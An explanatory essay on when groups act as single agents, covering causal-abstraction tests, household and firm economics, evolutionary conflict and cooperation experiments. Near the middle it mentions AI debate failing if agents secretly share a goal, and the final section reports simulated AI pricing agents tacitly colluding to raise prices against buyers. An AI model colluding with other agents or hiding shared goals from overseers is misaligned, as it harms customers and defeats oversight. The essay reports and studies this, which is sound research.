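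The result for median voting is more informative. Each country adopts the median of the emission levels that its citizens want, given what the other countries emit. Different citizens can be in the middle in different circumstances, so a single utility function of the assumed form is not guaranteed to fit. It still fits well for these changes, which lowered each citizen's *a* by no more than 0.1 from a starting value between 0.35 and 0.65. It might have fitted less well if the changes had been larger or more uneven.

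Under the random dictator rule, each country picks a citizen at random and pollutes as much as that citizen wants. Once we know who the dictators are, the countries behave exactly like agents with the assumed type of utility function. The simple model has to predict a single number before the draw, so much of its error probably comes from chance. A model that gave each country a randomly chosen goal could in principle reproduce the right probabilities. But a country under this rule has no single stable goal, like the committee that refuses a request in February and grants it in March.

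### How much freedom the translation has

The low errors are weaker evidence for collective agency than they seem, because ω can vary so freely. If the two countries from the earlier example emit 4 and 0, the formula predicts exactly these amounts when *B* = *D* = 1 and *A* is 16 for the first country and 8 for the second. A similar calculation works for any other pair of numbers. The network can set one number for each country after every change, so in principle it could fit any voting rule that doesn't involve chance, even one that always did the opposite of what citizens wanted. A low error therefore shows mainly that the network learned how pollution responds to the changes.

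The same problem arises for the table carriers. We could say that their goal is to slack when there is no fine and to lift when there is one. The single-agent model would then be right both times, but only because we chose each goal after seeing how the carriers behaved.

Researchers who study the insides of neural networks have found a more general version of this problem. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if the translation between them can be arbitrarily complicated. They perfectly matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for identifying who receives something in a sentence, although the models could not do that task. They conclude that this kind of matching, called causal abstraction, is uninformative unless we restrict the translation.

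Jørgensen and colleagues impose no general restriction on ω, and argue that any restrictions should come from the context. Their simulation does restrict it, by assuming that changes to citizens affect only *A*/*B*, not *D*/*B*. This is true by construction for Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting but not necessarily for median voting. They estimated *D*/*B* separately under these two rules, by changing only the citizens of *other* countries and observing how the country responded to total pollution. This comes closer to testing agency, because the country has to respond to the rest of the world as if its own goal had stayed the same.

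A stricter test could make each country's goal depend only on its own citizens. The network received the changes to all 1,000 citizens, so it could alter one country's goal because of a tax in another. The test could also replace the baseline, which ignores the changes, with a network that predicts pollution directly, without reference to agents. If the new network did as well with the same amount of data, treating countries as agents would have added nothing to the predictions.

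A test of this type doesn't need to require a perfect match. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), by Beckers, Halpern and Frederick Eberhardt, extends Beckers and Halpern's theory to inexact matches. But someone still has to decide which errors matter and what range of changes to average them over. For example, a country might look like a single agent when taxes rise slightly but split into factions when they double.

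### What the observer has to choose

The observer also has to choose which variables to include. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that this choice prevents anyone from measuring goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and its behavior often fits all three. In their view, a score describes only how well a formal model fits a system. Kenton and colleagues concede part of this, since their method can label a variable as a goal when the modeler leaves out the real goal further along the causal chain.

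A score therefore means little unless we know which variables and changes it is based on. But once two observers agree on these, they can test which of them predicts better. If one thinks a country wants to limit pollution and the other thinks it wants only to pollute less than its neighbor, they can look for a case in which the neighbor's emissions rise and the two goals would lead to different policies.

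Rajcic and Søgaard also object that calculating equilibria quickly becomes infeasible as the number of possible decisions grows. When two mice compete for cheese, for example, each has to consider what the other will do. Jørgensen and colleagues see this difficulty as a reason to model a group as one agent where that fits, because five countries are much easier to predict than 1,000 citizens. But checking the fit still requires knowing what the members would do. Researchers who can change the members' circumstances can sometimes observe this instead of calculating it.

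Nobody has yet published a trial of the test on deployed AI agents. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest applying it to AI debate, in which two agents argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth. This method may fail if the agents secretly pursue a common goal. The researchers also suggest looking for shared goals in networks of language model agents. However, the researchers' models describe equilibria, and agents that learn from one another may cycle without ever reaching one.

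Even a single language model agent's goal is hard to establish. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B find its way to a goal square in simple mazes. When they added a key that opened nothing, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went toward the key. The model may have had a second goal, or it may have learned that keys are usually useful. Its moves also became less accurate in larger mazes, which may reflect limited ability rather than a weaker goal. Arghal and colleagues therefore also examined the model's internal activity. They found a rough map of the maze, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it.

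Groups pose an additional problem because their members may each be competent and still coordinate badly. An experimenter could fit a goal to the joint behavior of the hundred copies that share a repair task, then disable ten copies or make one type of fault more urgent, and check whether the same goal predicts how the working copies divide the repairs. Some researchers instead measure how much information the members' actions carry jointly, which doesn't require proposing a goal. Economists test whether a household's spending fits a single utility function, which serves as the proposed goal.

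## Households, firms and economies as single agents

Economists often treat a household, a firm or a whole economy as one decision-maker with one utility function. They have tested this assumption most thoroughly on households, because surveys record what families buy and because prices and government benefits change for reasons unrelated to any particular family.

### What a single agent would buy

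If a couple shops as a single agent would, its purchases should satisfy a condition called *Slutsky symmetry*. Suppose the price of tea rises by a penny, and the couple receives just enough money to be as well off as before. The couple may then buy more or less coffee. Under Slutsky symmetry, a penny rise in the price of coffee, compensated in the same way, would change the couple's tea purchases by the same number of packets.

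The reason is that the cost of keeping the couple exactly as well off depends on the final prices, whatever order they changed in. When tea goes up by a penny, this cost rises by a penny for every packet of tea the couple buys. When coffee then goes up by a penny too, the cost rises by a penny for every packet of coffee the couple buys after the change in the price of tea. Raising the price of coffee first must add the same total, which is possible only if a penny on tea changes coffee purchases by exactly as much as a penny on coffee changes tea purchases.

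Two people who bargain over their spending may violate this condition, because a change in prices can also affect which of them gets their way.

A single agent would also *pool* its income. Its purchases would depend on how much money comes in, but not on which member receives it. If households pool their income, paying a government benefit to mothers instead of fathers will not change what families buy.

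### Singles and couples in Canada

In *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, Browning and Chiappori (1998) used Canadian spending data to test symmetry separately for single women, single men and couples without children. They found the data consistent with symmetry for both groups of singles, but very strongly rejected it for couples.

The comparison with singles makes this result much more convincing. Browning, Chiappori and Weiss (2010) point out in *The Economics of the Family* that symmetry often fails in survey data for reasons unrelated to how many people make the decisions. For example, researchers may have assumed the wrong mathematical form for demand or grouped goods badly. But the Canadian test made mostly the same assumptions for all three groups, so such mistakes should have made symmetry fail for singles too.

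A later study of Turkish households, which had faced large changes in relative prices because of high inflation, found the same difference between singles and couples. Traditional rural households were an exception. Their purchases were consistent with a single decision-maker, but the test cannot show whether the members agreed or one of them decided for everyone.

### The British child benefit

In 1977, the British government began to replace a tax allowance for children, which mostly raised fathers' take-home pay, with a tax-free benefit paid to mothers. For a family with two children, the benefit equaled 8% of male earnings. The economists Shelly Lundberg, Robert Pollak and Terence Wales tested pooling by comparing what families bought before and after the change. Spending on children's clothing and on women's clothing both rose significantly relative to spending on men's clothing. Jennifer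 Ward-Batts later analyzed individual household records, and her estimates imply that spending on women's clothing rose by about 22% while spending on men's fell by 43%.

Hotchkiss (2005), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, objected that childless couples, whom the reform did not affect, had also started to spend relatively more on women's clothing. Ward-Batts replied that the timing of this shift did not match the reform, and Browning and colleagues find the reply convincing. The reform also made some families considerably richer, which complicates the comparison.

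A person deciding alone may also treat money differently depending on where it comes from. Blow, Walker and Zhu (2007), in *Who Benefits from Child Benefit?*, studied British spending from 1980 to 2000, when nearly all mothers in couples already received the benefit. Parents spent unexpected increases in it mostly on goods for adults. In couples with one child, about half of each extra pound went on alcohol. Blow and colleagues suggest that parents protect their children's spending from shocks, so the adults absorb both the losses and the gains. Single parents, who had no partner to bargain with, also spent the money disproportionately on adult goods. Finding that a household spends benefit money differently from other money is therefore not enough to show that it contains two agents. But this pattern cannot easily explain why spending moved toward children's clothing after the 1970s reform.

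Esther Duflo's study of South African pensions avoids the problem, because the money came from the same program whoever received it. She found that a pension paid to a grandmother greatly improved the health of the girls in the household, while the same amount paid to a grandfather had no significant effect.

Who receives the money still seems to matter in Britain, though perhaps for different goods. Fisher (2015), in *British tax credit simplification, the intra-household distribution of income and family consumption*, examined a 2003 reform that moved tax credits for children from fathers' wages to the main carer, usually the mother. For a family with two children, the payment was worth about 8% of household spending. Fisher compared low-income couples with middle-income couples, who were less affected, in a sample of 3,757. This time, Fisher detected no shift in spending on clothing. Low-income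 couples cut their spending on gambling by about a third and spent more on toys and home improvements, though spending on home improvements had started at only £1.31 a week.

Fisher suggests that clothes had become too cheap to argue about, and that men who think they may leave have less reason to want a better kitchen. These explanations are plausible, but they were partly devised after the results were known, and when a study tests more than a dozen goods, a few may appear to change by chance.

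Even a household that passes the pooling test may not be a single agent. *Distributional Effects in Household Models* (2007) shows that partners who do not cooperate can appear to pool their income if both pay toward something they share. Suppose both partners pay toward heating. If £10 of income moves from one to the other, the first can pay £10 less and the second £10 more, leaving the temperature and each partner's other spending unchanged. This works only while both partners contribute.

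### The collective model

In this research, the single-agent household has largely given way to a model that assumes only that couples reach Pareto optimal outcomes. Such a household acts as if it were maximizing a weighted sum of its members' utilities, like the group in Harsanyi's theorem, but the weights can change with prices, incomes and anything else that affects the members' bargaining power. Things that affect only bargaining power, such as divorce laws that favor one partner, are called *distribution factors*.

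The model allows only one kind of violation of symmetry. In a couple, all the effects of bargaining power pass through one number, the relative weight of the two partners. The table of compensated price effects must therefore equal a symmetric table plus a second table whose rows are all multiples of one another. A test needs data on at least five goods to detect a violation of this rule. The Canadian couples, who failed the test for a single agent, passed this one.

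Distribution factors provide another test. Suppose that when a wife's share of the couple's income rises, the couple spends £4 more on restaurants and £2 less on tools. If a new divorce law that favors wives leads the same couple to spend £2 more on restaurants, it should also lead them to spend £1 less on tools, because both changes affect spending by shifting the same weight. With only one distribution factor and no changes in prices, no data could contradict the model.

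The weights may not change much. Among Canadian couples in which both partners worked full time, a wife who earned 75% of the couple's income controlled only 2.3 percentage points more of its spending than one who earned 25%.

Browning and colleagues acknowledge that researchers in rich countries have hardly tested the collective model against rivals other than the single-agent model. Some households also appear to waste resources. In Burkina Faso, Christopher Udry found that families farmed women's plots less intensively than similar plots controlled by men. The families could have grown more by moving some labor and fertilizer to the women's plots, so their arrangements were not Pareto optimal. No set of weights would therefore make such a family equivalent to a single agent.

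### When shareholders agree

Economists usually assume that a firm maximizes its profit or, when profits arrive over several years, its market value. The classic justification is *Fisher separation*, after the economist Irving Fisher. Suppose a firm with two owners can pay out 100 now or invest the money and pay out 120 next year. One owner wants to spend now and the other wants to save. If both can borrow and lend at 10%, even the impatient owner prefers the investment, because she can borrow about 109 against next year's 120 and spend it now. The firm can therefore ignore when its owners want to spend. But if she had to borrow at 25%, she could raise only 96 and would vote for the immediate payout.

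Shareholders agree that a firm should maximize its market value if they care only about money, the firm cannot influence prices, and they can trade freely across time and insure against every risk. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) describes what happens when these conditions fail. A General Motors shareholder who buys its cars may want lower prices, and one who works there may want higher wages. Someone who also owns shares in its competitors may want all these companies to compete less, as in a cartel.

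Hart and Zingales are mainly concerned with shareholders who care about the harm a firm does. Milton Friedman argued that such shareholders should let the firm make as much money as possible and then give their dividends to a good cause. Hart and Zingales reply that this works only if shareholders can undo the harm as cheaply as the firm could have avoided it. Someone who worries about mass shootings may prefer that Walmart stop selling high-capacity magazines, because donating the profits to gun control may achieve less.

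In their model, a firm chooses between a clean and a dirty technology. For example, the clean one might earn 80, while the dirty one earns 100 but does damage of 50 to other people. A shareholder who feels responsible for the decision counts some fraction *λ* of this damage against the profit. She votes for the clean technology if 80 is more than 100 − 50*λ*, that is, if *λ* is above 0.4. If the damage were only 20, *λ* would have to be above 1, so nobody would vote to prevent it. This is Friedman's case, in which shareholders can do the same good at the same cost by donating the money themselves.

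The firm can behave like a single agent even when its shareholders disagree. For example, five shareholders with equal stakes might have *λ* values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. They would choose the clean technology by three votes to two. If the dirty technology's profit rose to 110, the threshold would become 0.6, and they would choose the dirty one by three votes to two. On any question of this kind, the firm does what the middle shareholder wants, so it acts like a single owner whose *λ* is 0.5.

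But if that shareholder sells her stake to someone whose *λ* is 0.1, the middle value falls to 0.3, and the firm chooses the dirty technology even at the original profits. Under Fisher separation, the sale would have made no difference, because the firm's goal is "independent from shareholders" (Zingales 2019). Without Fisher separation, an observer has to keep track of who owns the shares.

Takeovers can also push a firm back toward maximizing its market value. A buyer could offer slightly more than 80 for the clean firm and then run it as a dirty one worth 100. Individual shareholders may sell even if they would have voted against the change, since none of them feels responsible for the outcome. Still, *The New Corporate Governance* (Hart and Zingales, 2022) reports a dramatic increase in shareholder activism on social and environmental issues, some of it in favor of actions that may reduce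 market value.

### Holmstrom's theorem on teams

Even when everyone in a firm wants more profit, they may not work hard enough to produce it. Suppose ten partners share their firm's output equally. Output is the sum of their efforts, and an effort of *e* costs the partner who makes it ½*e*².

Each extra unit of effort adds one unit to output, but the partner who makes it receives only a tenth of the gain. The cost of extra effort rises in proportion to *e*, so each partner stops at *e* = 0.1, although the group would gain from extra effort until *e* reaches 1.

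| | Effort by each | Total output | Each partner's share | Each partner's cost | Each partner's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Partners decide separately** | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.095 |
| **Efficient effort** | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The partners are in a social dilemma that they cannot solve by changing how they divide the output. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) proved that if a team can observe only its total output and always divides all of it among the members, no sharing rule makes efficient effort a Nash equilibrium.

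A quick argument is that each partner works efficiently only if they receive the full value of any extra output. Ten partners would then have to receive ten extra units between them for every extra unit they produce. Border's *Moral hazard in teams* warns that this argument covers only rules under which payments change smoothly with output, and a team might instead use a rule with sudden jumps, such as a bonus for reaching a target.

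The same idea works for rules with jumps. Suppose all ten partners supply 1, and one of them considers supplying 0.9 instead. This would lower the partner's cost from 0.5 to 0.405, a saving of 0.095. To deter this, the rule must cut the partner's pay by at least that much when output falls from 10 to 9.9. But nobody can see which of the ten slacked, so the rule must cut everyone's pay by at least 0.095, or 0.95 in total. Output has fallen by only 0.1, so the partners would have to give up at least 0.85 of the remaining output.

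An outside owner can solve this problem by promising each worker 1 if output reaches 10 and nothing if it falls short, and keeping whatever the workers forfeit. A worker who expects the other nine to supply 1 then gains 0.5 by doing the same, and cannot gain by doing less. Holmstrom argued that this gives firms with outside owners an advantage over partnerships. Partners could instead agree to destroy whatever they produce if output falls short, but once it did, they would all prefer to cancel the agreement and share the output.

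The owner's contract has two weaknesses. If a worker expects the others to do nothing, doing nothing is the best response, because reaching an output of 10 alone would cost 50. The owner would also profit by bribing one worker to do nothing. Output would then be 9, all of which the owner could keep, and the worker would accept any bribe above the 0.5 they would have gained by working.

Another solution is possible when team members are risk-averse. If output falls short, the team can choose one member at random, impose a large fine, and divide the money among the others (Rasmusen 1987). All the output stays within the team, and members who fear the fine enough will work efficiently.

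If a firm can observe each person's effort, it doesn't need any of these schemes. It can pay each person for what they contribute, so that each of the ten earns 1 by supplying 1. The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that firms exist partly for this reason. One person specializes in monitoring the others and keeps the remaining profit, which gives that person an incentive to monitor well. A manager with the right to assign tasks and dismiss people can also require an effort of 1, but only if the manager can tell when someone disobeys.

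The unsupervised partnership also acts like a single agent. Each partner makes the choice that a single decision-maker would make if it controlled all ten partners and maximized a tenth of total output, minus the full cost of everyone's effort. This remains true if effort becomes more costly for some partners or more productive for all of them, as long as the shares stay the same. But none of the partners has this goal, and they would all be better off if the group pursued a different one. A group can therefore be highly predictable as a single agent and still serve its members badly.

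### The representative consumer

Many models of whole economies contain a single *representative consumer* whose purchases stand for everyone's. In 1953, the economist William Gorman worked out when this is valid however income is distributed. At given prices, everyone, rich or poor, must spend an extra pound in the same way. Moving a pound from one person to another then leaves total purchases unchanged, so only total income matters. This is the pooling condition from research on households, extended to a whole country. The condition does not hold in practice, partly because poor families spend more of an extra pound on food than rich ones do.

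Without Gorman's condition, we can infer very little about how the whole economy will behave from the fact that its members are rational. Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved this in the early 1970s. They studied formulas for how much more of each good people want to buy than to sell at each set of prices. If such a formula is continuous, depends only on relative prices, and makes the total value of purchases equal the total value of sales, then some economy of perfectly rational consumers follows it exactly, at least when no price is close to zero. The economy needs only as many consumers as there are goods.

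In the collective model, a couple's purchases can depart from symmetry in only one way, because a single number describes its balance of power. A household of three has two such numbers, and a household of ten has nine. The more members a group has compared with the number of goods, the less their individual rationality restricts the group's combined purchases. Data on individual incomes can restore some predictions, because an observer can then check whether each person could have afforded to behave differently.

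A group's purchases sometimes match those of a representative consumer even when Gorman's condition fails. The economist Alan Kirman pointed out in 1992 that the representative may then prefer an outcome that every member rejects.

Suppose an economy consists of Ida and Joe, who always have equal incomes and buy only rice and tea. Ida's utility from *r* units of rice and *t* units of tea is 140 ln *r* + *t*, and Joe's is *r* + 40 ln *t*. As long as neither is too poor, their combined purchases *R* and *T* are exactly those of a single consumer who maximizes (*R* + 80) × (*T* + 280). In the first year, both goods cost 1 and each person's income is 140. In the second year, rice costs 4, tea still costs 1, and each person's income is 339.

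| | Ida buys | Joe buys | Ida's utility | Joe's utility | Representative's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First year** | 140 rice, 0 tea | 100 rice, 40 tea | 691.8 | 247.6 | 102,400 |
| **Second year** | 35 rice, 199 tea | 44.75 rice, 160 tea | 696.7 | 247.8 | 102,080 |

Ida and Joe are both better off in the second year, but the representative consumer is worse off. An economist who used the representative consumer to decide which year was better would get the wrong answer, even though the model predicts every purchase correctly. The model would also stop predicting purchases correctly if income shifted from Joe to Ida, because she spends each extra pound on tea and he spends his on rice.

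### Which groups pass, and for which questions

A single-agent model is most reliable when something changes outside the group and the balance of power inside it stays the same. It may predict quite well how a couple will respond to a general rise in income, or how a closely supervised firm will respond to a higher price for its product. Predicting what happens when a benefit moves from a father to a mother, or when a block of shares changes owners, usually requires knowing what each person wants and how much influence they have.

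Couples seem to occupy a middle position, since they generally fail the test for an agent with fixed goals but often pass the test for one whose goals shift with bargaining power. Firms can come closer to having fixed goals when their owners care only about money and can use good financial markets, though the firms still need a way to get their employees to work toward those goals. Whole economies have the weakest claim to being single agents, since a representative consumer usually exists only under conditions that real economies do not meet. Even when one exists, its preferences are not a reliable guide to what is good for the people it represents.

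## Why cooperation at one level can be conflict at another

"Cooperative" describes how someone's behavior affects a particular group, so the same act can be cooperative at one level and hostile at another. The ten partners whose small shares gave them too little reason to work hard would all gain if they all worked hard, but others might not. If the partners' business is collecting protection money from shopkeepers, the shopkeepers are better off when the partners slack. Similarly, a shop that refuses to join a price-fixing ring hurts the other shops but helps their customers.

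Conflict also arises when members gain at the expense of their own group. Biologists have worked out the mathematics of these conflicts most fully, because they needed to explain how a trait can spread even though it reduces the number of offspring its bearers have.

### Selection within and between groups

Suppose some animals in two groups of 100 cooperate, perhaps by giving alarm calls. Each animal has 1 offspring plus 5 times the share of cooperators in its group, but cooperators have 0.5 fewer offspring because calling is risky. Offspring behave like their parents.

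| | Cooperators at first | Offspring per cooperator | Offspring per non-cooperator | Cooperators among offspring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First group** | 80 of 100 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 360 of 460 (78%) |
| **Second group** | 20 of 100 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 30 of 190 (16%) |
| **Both together** | 100 of 200 (50%) | 3.9 | 2.6 | 390 of 650 (60%) |

In both groups, cooperators do worse than the other members, so their share of each group falls. But their share of the whole population rises from 50% to 60%, because the more cooperative group produces most of the next generation.

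Around 1970, George Price found an equation that separates these two effects. *The Price equation program* (2018) gives it in this form:

Δ*p̄* = Cov(*w*, *p*) + E(*w*Δ*p*)

Here *p* is the share of cooperators in a group, Δ*p* is the change in that share, and *w* is the group's offspring per member divided by the average for the whole population. The first term, a covariance, measures how much faster the more cooperative groups grow. The second term averages Δ*p* across groups, giving more weight to groups that grow faster.

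The population averages 3.25 offspring per member. The first group averages 4.6, so its *w* is 1.415, and the second averages 1.9, so its *w* is 0.585. The first group's share of cooperators is 0.3 above average and its *w* is 0.415 above average, while the second group is below average by the same amounts. The covariance is therefore 0.3 × 0.415, or about 12.5 percentage points. Within the groups, the share of cooperators falls by 1.7 points in the first and 4.2 in the second, for a weighted average of −2.5. Overall, the share rises by 10 points.

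The first term depends on the groups being different. If each group had started with 50 cooperators, there would have been no selection between them, and the cooperators' share would have fallen to 46%. Even in the original example, the gain doesn't last if the groups never mix. The first group soon makes up nearly the whole population, so the decline in cooperators inside it becomes the overall trend. Their share of the population peaks at about 71% after four generations and then falls. Cooperation survives only if something keeps making the groups different, as can happen when a few close relatives found each new group.

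### Group selection and kin selection

In 1962, the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards proposed that animals limit their own breeding for the good of their group. Critics such as George Williams and John Maynard Smith replied that animals that bred freely would usually take over within such a group. W. D. Hamilton explained helping differently, by what is now called kin selection. A gene for helping can spread if recipients tend to carry the gene too, as relatives do. Hamilton's rule is that helping spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *r* measures how strongly helpers and recipients resemble each other genetically, *b* is how much the help increases the recipients' reproduction, and *c* is how much it reduces the helper's.

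The rule gives the same answer as Price's equation in the example. The average cooperator lives in a group where 68% cooperate, and the average non-cooperator in one where 32% do. The difference, 0.36, is *r*. Each cooperator adds 5 offspring to its group in total and gives up 0.5 of its own. Cooperation spreads because 0.36 × 5 = 1.8, which is greater than 0.5. The difference of 1.3 equals the average cooperator's 3.9 offspring minus the average non-cooperator's 2.6.

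The 0.36 is also the fraction of the total variation in cooperation that lies between the groups. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) uses this double meaning of *r* to show that group selection and kin selection are exactly equivalent.

The equivalence doesn't settle which account describes the causes. Price's equation is an identity, so it holds for any population, even one where groups have no effect on breeding. Suppose fast breeders have 2 offspring and slow breeders have 1, whichever group they are in. If there are two groups of 100, one with 80 fast breeders and the other with 20, the fast breeders' overall share rises from 50% to 67%. In the equation, 6 of those 17 points count as selection between groups, although no animal has affected any other. Hamilton's *r* doesn't identify the causes either, since it can be high because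 cooperators are relatives or because they seek each other out.

Biologists also disagree about which approach is more useful. In 2010, Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson argued that ordinary models of natural selection make kin selection theory unnecessary, and more than 130 scientists signed a reply defending it. Part of the disagreement is about what *b* and *c* mean. If biologists calculate them afterward from how many offspring each individual had, the rule always holds but predicts little.

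Neither account shows that a group is an agent, because the first group outgrows the second without having any goal or representation of its surroundings.

### How parts became individuals

Some groups have nevertheless become so unified that we no longer think of them as groups. Genes joined into chromosomes, single cells formed bodies, and some insects formed colonies. Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry called these events major transitions in evolution. *Cancer and intercellular cooperation* explains that after a transition, the units can no longer reproduce independently. In Price's equation, the change within the group has fallen almost to zero, so a part can gain only if the whole does well.

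One way to achieve this is to divide things fairly. An animal has two copies of most chromosomes, and each copy normally has an even chance of getting into a given sperm or egg. A gene with better than even odds could spread even if it harmed the animal. In mice, a stretch of chromosome called the *t* haplotype disables the sperm that lack it and so reaches 90% or more of a male carrier's offspring. Males with two copies are sterile. Sterility also stops genes on other chromosomes from being passed on, and the biased odds don't help those genes, so selection favors any of them that restore even odds.

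Honeybee workers police each other's reproduction. They don't mate, but they can lay unfertilized eggs that develop into males. A worker's relatedness is 1/2 to her own son, 1/4 to a son of the queen, 3/8 to the son of a worker with the same father, and 1/8 to the son of a worker with a different father. If the queen has mated equally with ten males, a worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons is 0.1 × 3/8 + 0.9 × 1/8 = 0.15, which is less than the 1/4 for the queen's sons. Selection therefore favors workers who lay their own eggs and eat other workers' eggs but not the queen's. When nearly all workers' eggs get eaten, laying rarely produces a son, and most workers don't try. If the queen had mated only once, the average would be 3/8, and this reason for policing would disappear.

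Biologists have recently disputed how much such conflicts mattered. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, partly agrees with those who think they mattered little. The cells of a body that grows from one cell are clones, so they had no conflict at the start. But an insect colony begins as a family whose members differ genetically, and Bourke argues that it had serious conflicts from the beginning, especially over who would replace the founding queen.

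However, clones don't stay identical. Cells mutate as the body ages, and a mutant that divides faster than its neighbors increases its share of the body, just as non-cooperators increase their share of a group. Cancer is a return of this old conflict between cells. Selection between bodies has favored genes that stop damaged cells from dividing or make them destroy themselves. A tumor usually dies with its host, but a few can spread to new hosts. One spreads between Tasmanian devils when they bite each other, and has outlived the animal it came from.

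Even a highly unified colony may be one agent only for some purposes. *The geometry of evolutionary conflict* describes a view on which a colony of social insects acts as a single organism when it forages, because its members' interests agree, but not when it divides food between male and female larvae, because the members' interests differ. An observer could then use a single goal to predict where the colony will look for nectar, but would need to know about the factions to predict which larvae it feeds. Conflict over one trait can also make a colony worse at things its members agree on, if the same mutations affect both.

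### Loyalty and hostility

When people make sacrifices for their side in a conflict, they may want to help their own group, hurt the other one, or both. The psychologist Gary Bornstein studied such conflicts with a game called the intergroup prisoner's dilemma. Contributing to a shared pool in this game both helps one's own group and harms the other, so researchers can't tell which motive a contributor has. In 2008, Nir Halevy, Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv added a second pool that helps the contributor's group without affecting the other.

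Suppose each group has three people, and a token is worth 2 to anyone who keeps it. A token put in either pool pays 1 to each member of the contributor's group, and a token put in the harmful pool also takes 1 from each member of the other group.

| What a player does with a token | Player gets | Player's group gets | Other group gets | Both groups get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Keeps it** | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
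| **Puts it in the harmless pool** | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **Puts it in the harmful pool** | 1 | 3 | −3 | 0 |

A selfish player keeps the token, and a loyal one can use either pool. If only the harmful pool exists, as in Bornstein's original game, the selfish player does more for the six players as a whole than the loyal one, even though the selfish player's own group might see keeping the token as desertion.

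When players could contribute to either pool, they gave almost exclusively to the harmless one. Letting the members of each group talk beforehand increased these contributions but did not make the players more aggressive. In a later experiment, where groups of three played repeatedly, having the harmless pool significantly reduced conflict between the groups.

These groups had no history before the experiment, but Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, studied football fans and supporters of political parties. Hostility mattered more when people could express it by withholding help instead of doing harm, especially toward groups they strongly disliked. Fans who would not pay to hurt a rival's supporters may still make an effort to avoid benefiting them.

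### Punishment in sixteen cities

People often sustain cooperation by punishing those who don't contribute, much as bees police each other. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) tested how well this works with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four played ten rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and could contribute any number of them to a common project, which paid each of the four players 0.4 tokens for every token contributed. A player who contributed one token therefore lost 0.6, while the group gained 0.6. In one version, players could then anonymously pay one token to make another player lose three.

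| City | Average contribution without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| **Boston** | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| **Copenhagen** | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| **Melbourne** | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| **Muscat** | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| **Athens** | 6.4 | 5.7 |

The students in Muscat were slightly more cooperative than those in Boston until punishment became possible. People in Boston punished almost exclusively those who had contributed less than they had. People in Muscat and Athens also punished those who had contributed as much or more, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. Cities with more antisocial punishment had lower contributions, with a rank correlation of −0.90. Punishment raised contributions at least somewhat reliably in 11 of the 16 cities.

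Revenge explains part of this. Players who lost tokens to punishment in one round punished cooperators more in the next, perhaps guessing that the cooperators were responsible. Antisocial punishment was also more severe in countries where people more readily excuse tax evasion and fare dodging, and where the rule of law is weaker. These conditions tend to occur together, and a comparison of 16 groups of students can't establish which matters.

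Another explanation that Herrmann and colleagues consider is that people in some societies cooperate mainly within close networks and treat strangers as outsiders. Participants were anonymous, so a student who is generous to relatives and friends might have seen the other three players as a rival group. If so, the experiment measured whom people regard as their group more than how cooperative they are.

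### Sellers who cooperate against buyers

Sellers who try to collude on prices face a social dilemma, and buyers are better off if the sellers fail to solve it. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) simulated a market in which four AI agents sell similar products that cost 1 to make. The table compares the prices they would charge if each maximized its own profit in a single round with the prices that maximize their joint profit. The buyers' gain is what the products are worth to them minus what they pay.

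| | Price | Sellers' total profit | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Competition** | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.02 | 1.35 |
| **Joint monopoly** | 2.05 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 1.16 |

The sellers gain 0.47 by keeping prices high, and the buyers lose 0.66. Each seller is also tempted to cheat, because cutting its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. But if the others respond by competing from then on, the cheat gains 0.14 once and loses 0.12 in every later round. Sellers who care enough about the future can therefore keep prices high without making an agreement. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) starts from this long-known result in game theory.

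Earlier research had shown that software can reach such outcomes. As Lee recounts, Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported in 2020 that simple programs learned by trial and error to charge high prices and to punish any program that cut its price. In Germany, margins at pairs of competing petrol stations rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. In 2024, Sara Fish and colleagues found that agents built on GPT-4 quickly arrived at high prices when told to maximize long-run profit, though small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went.

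In all the simulations, the sellers usually ran the same program. Lee mixed agents built on the cheapest models from four companies, gave them no way to communicate, and ran each combination 20 times for 200 rounds. On a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the joint monopoly profit, markets with four Claude agents reached 79%, Gemini markets 72% and DeepSeek markets 24%. The GPT markets scored −15%, but buyers didn't benefit, because most prices had drifted so high that the sellers lost customers. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude agents reached 92%, while those with one agent of each kind reached only 2%. Mixing models therefore doesn't reliably protect buyers. Stronger models, or the same ones with more time to reason, may behave differently.

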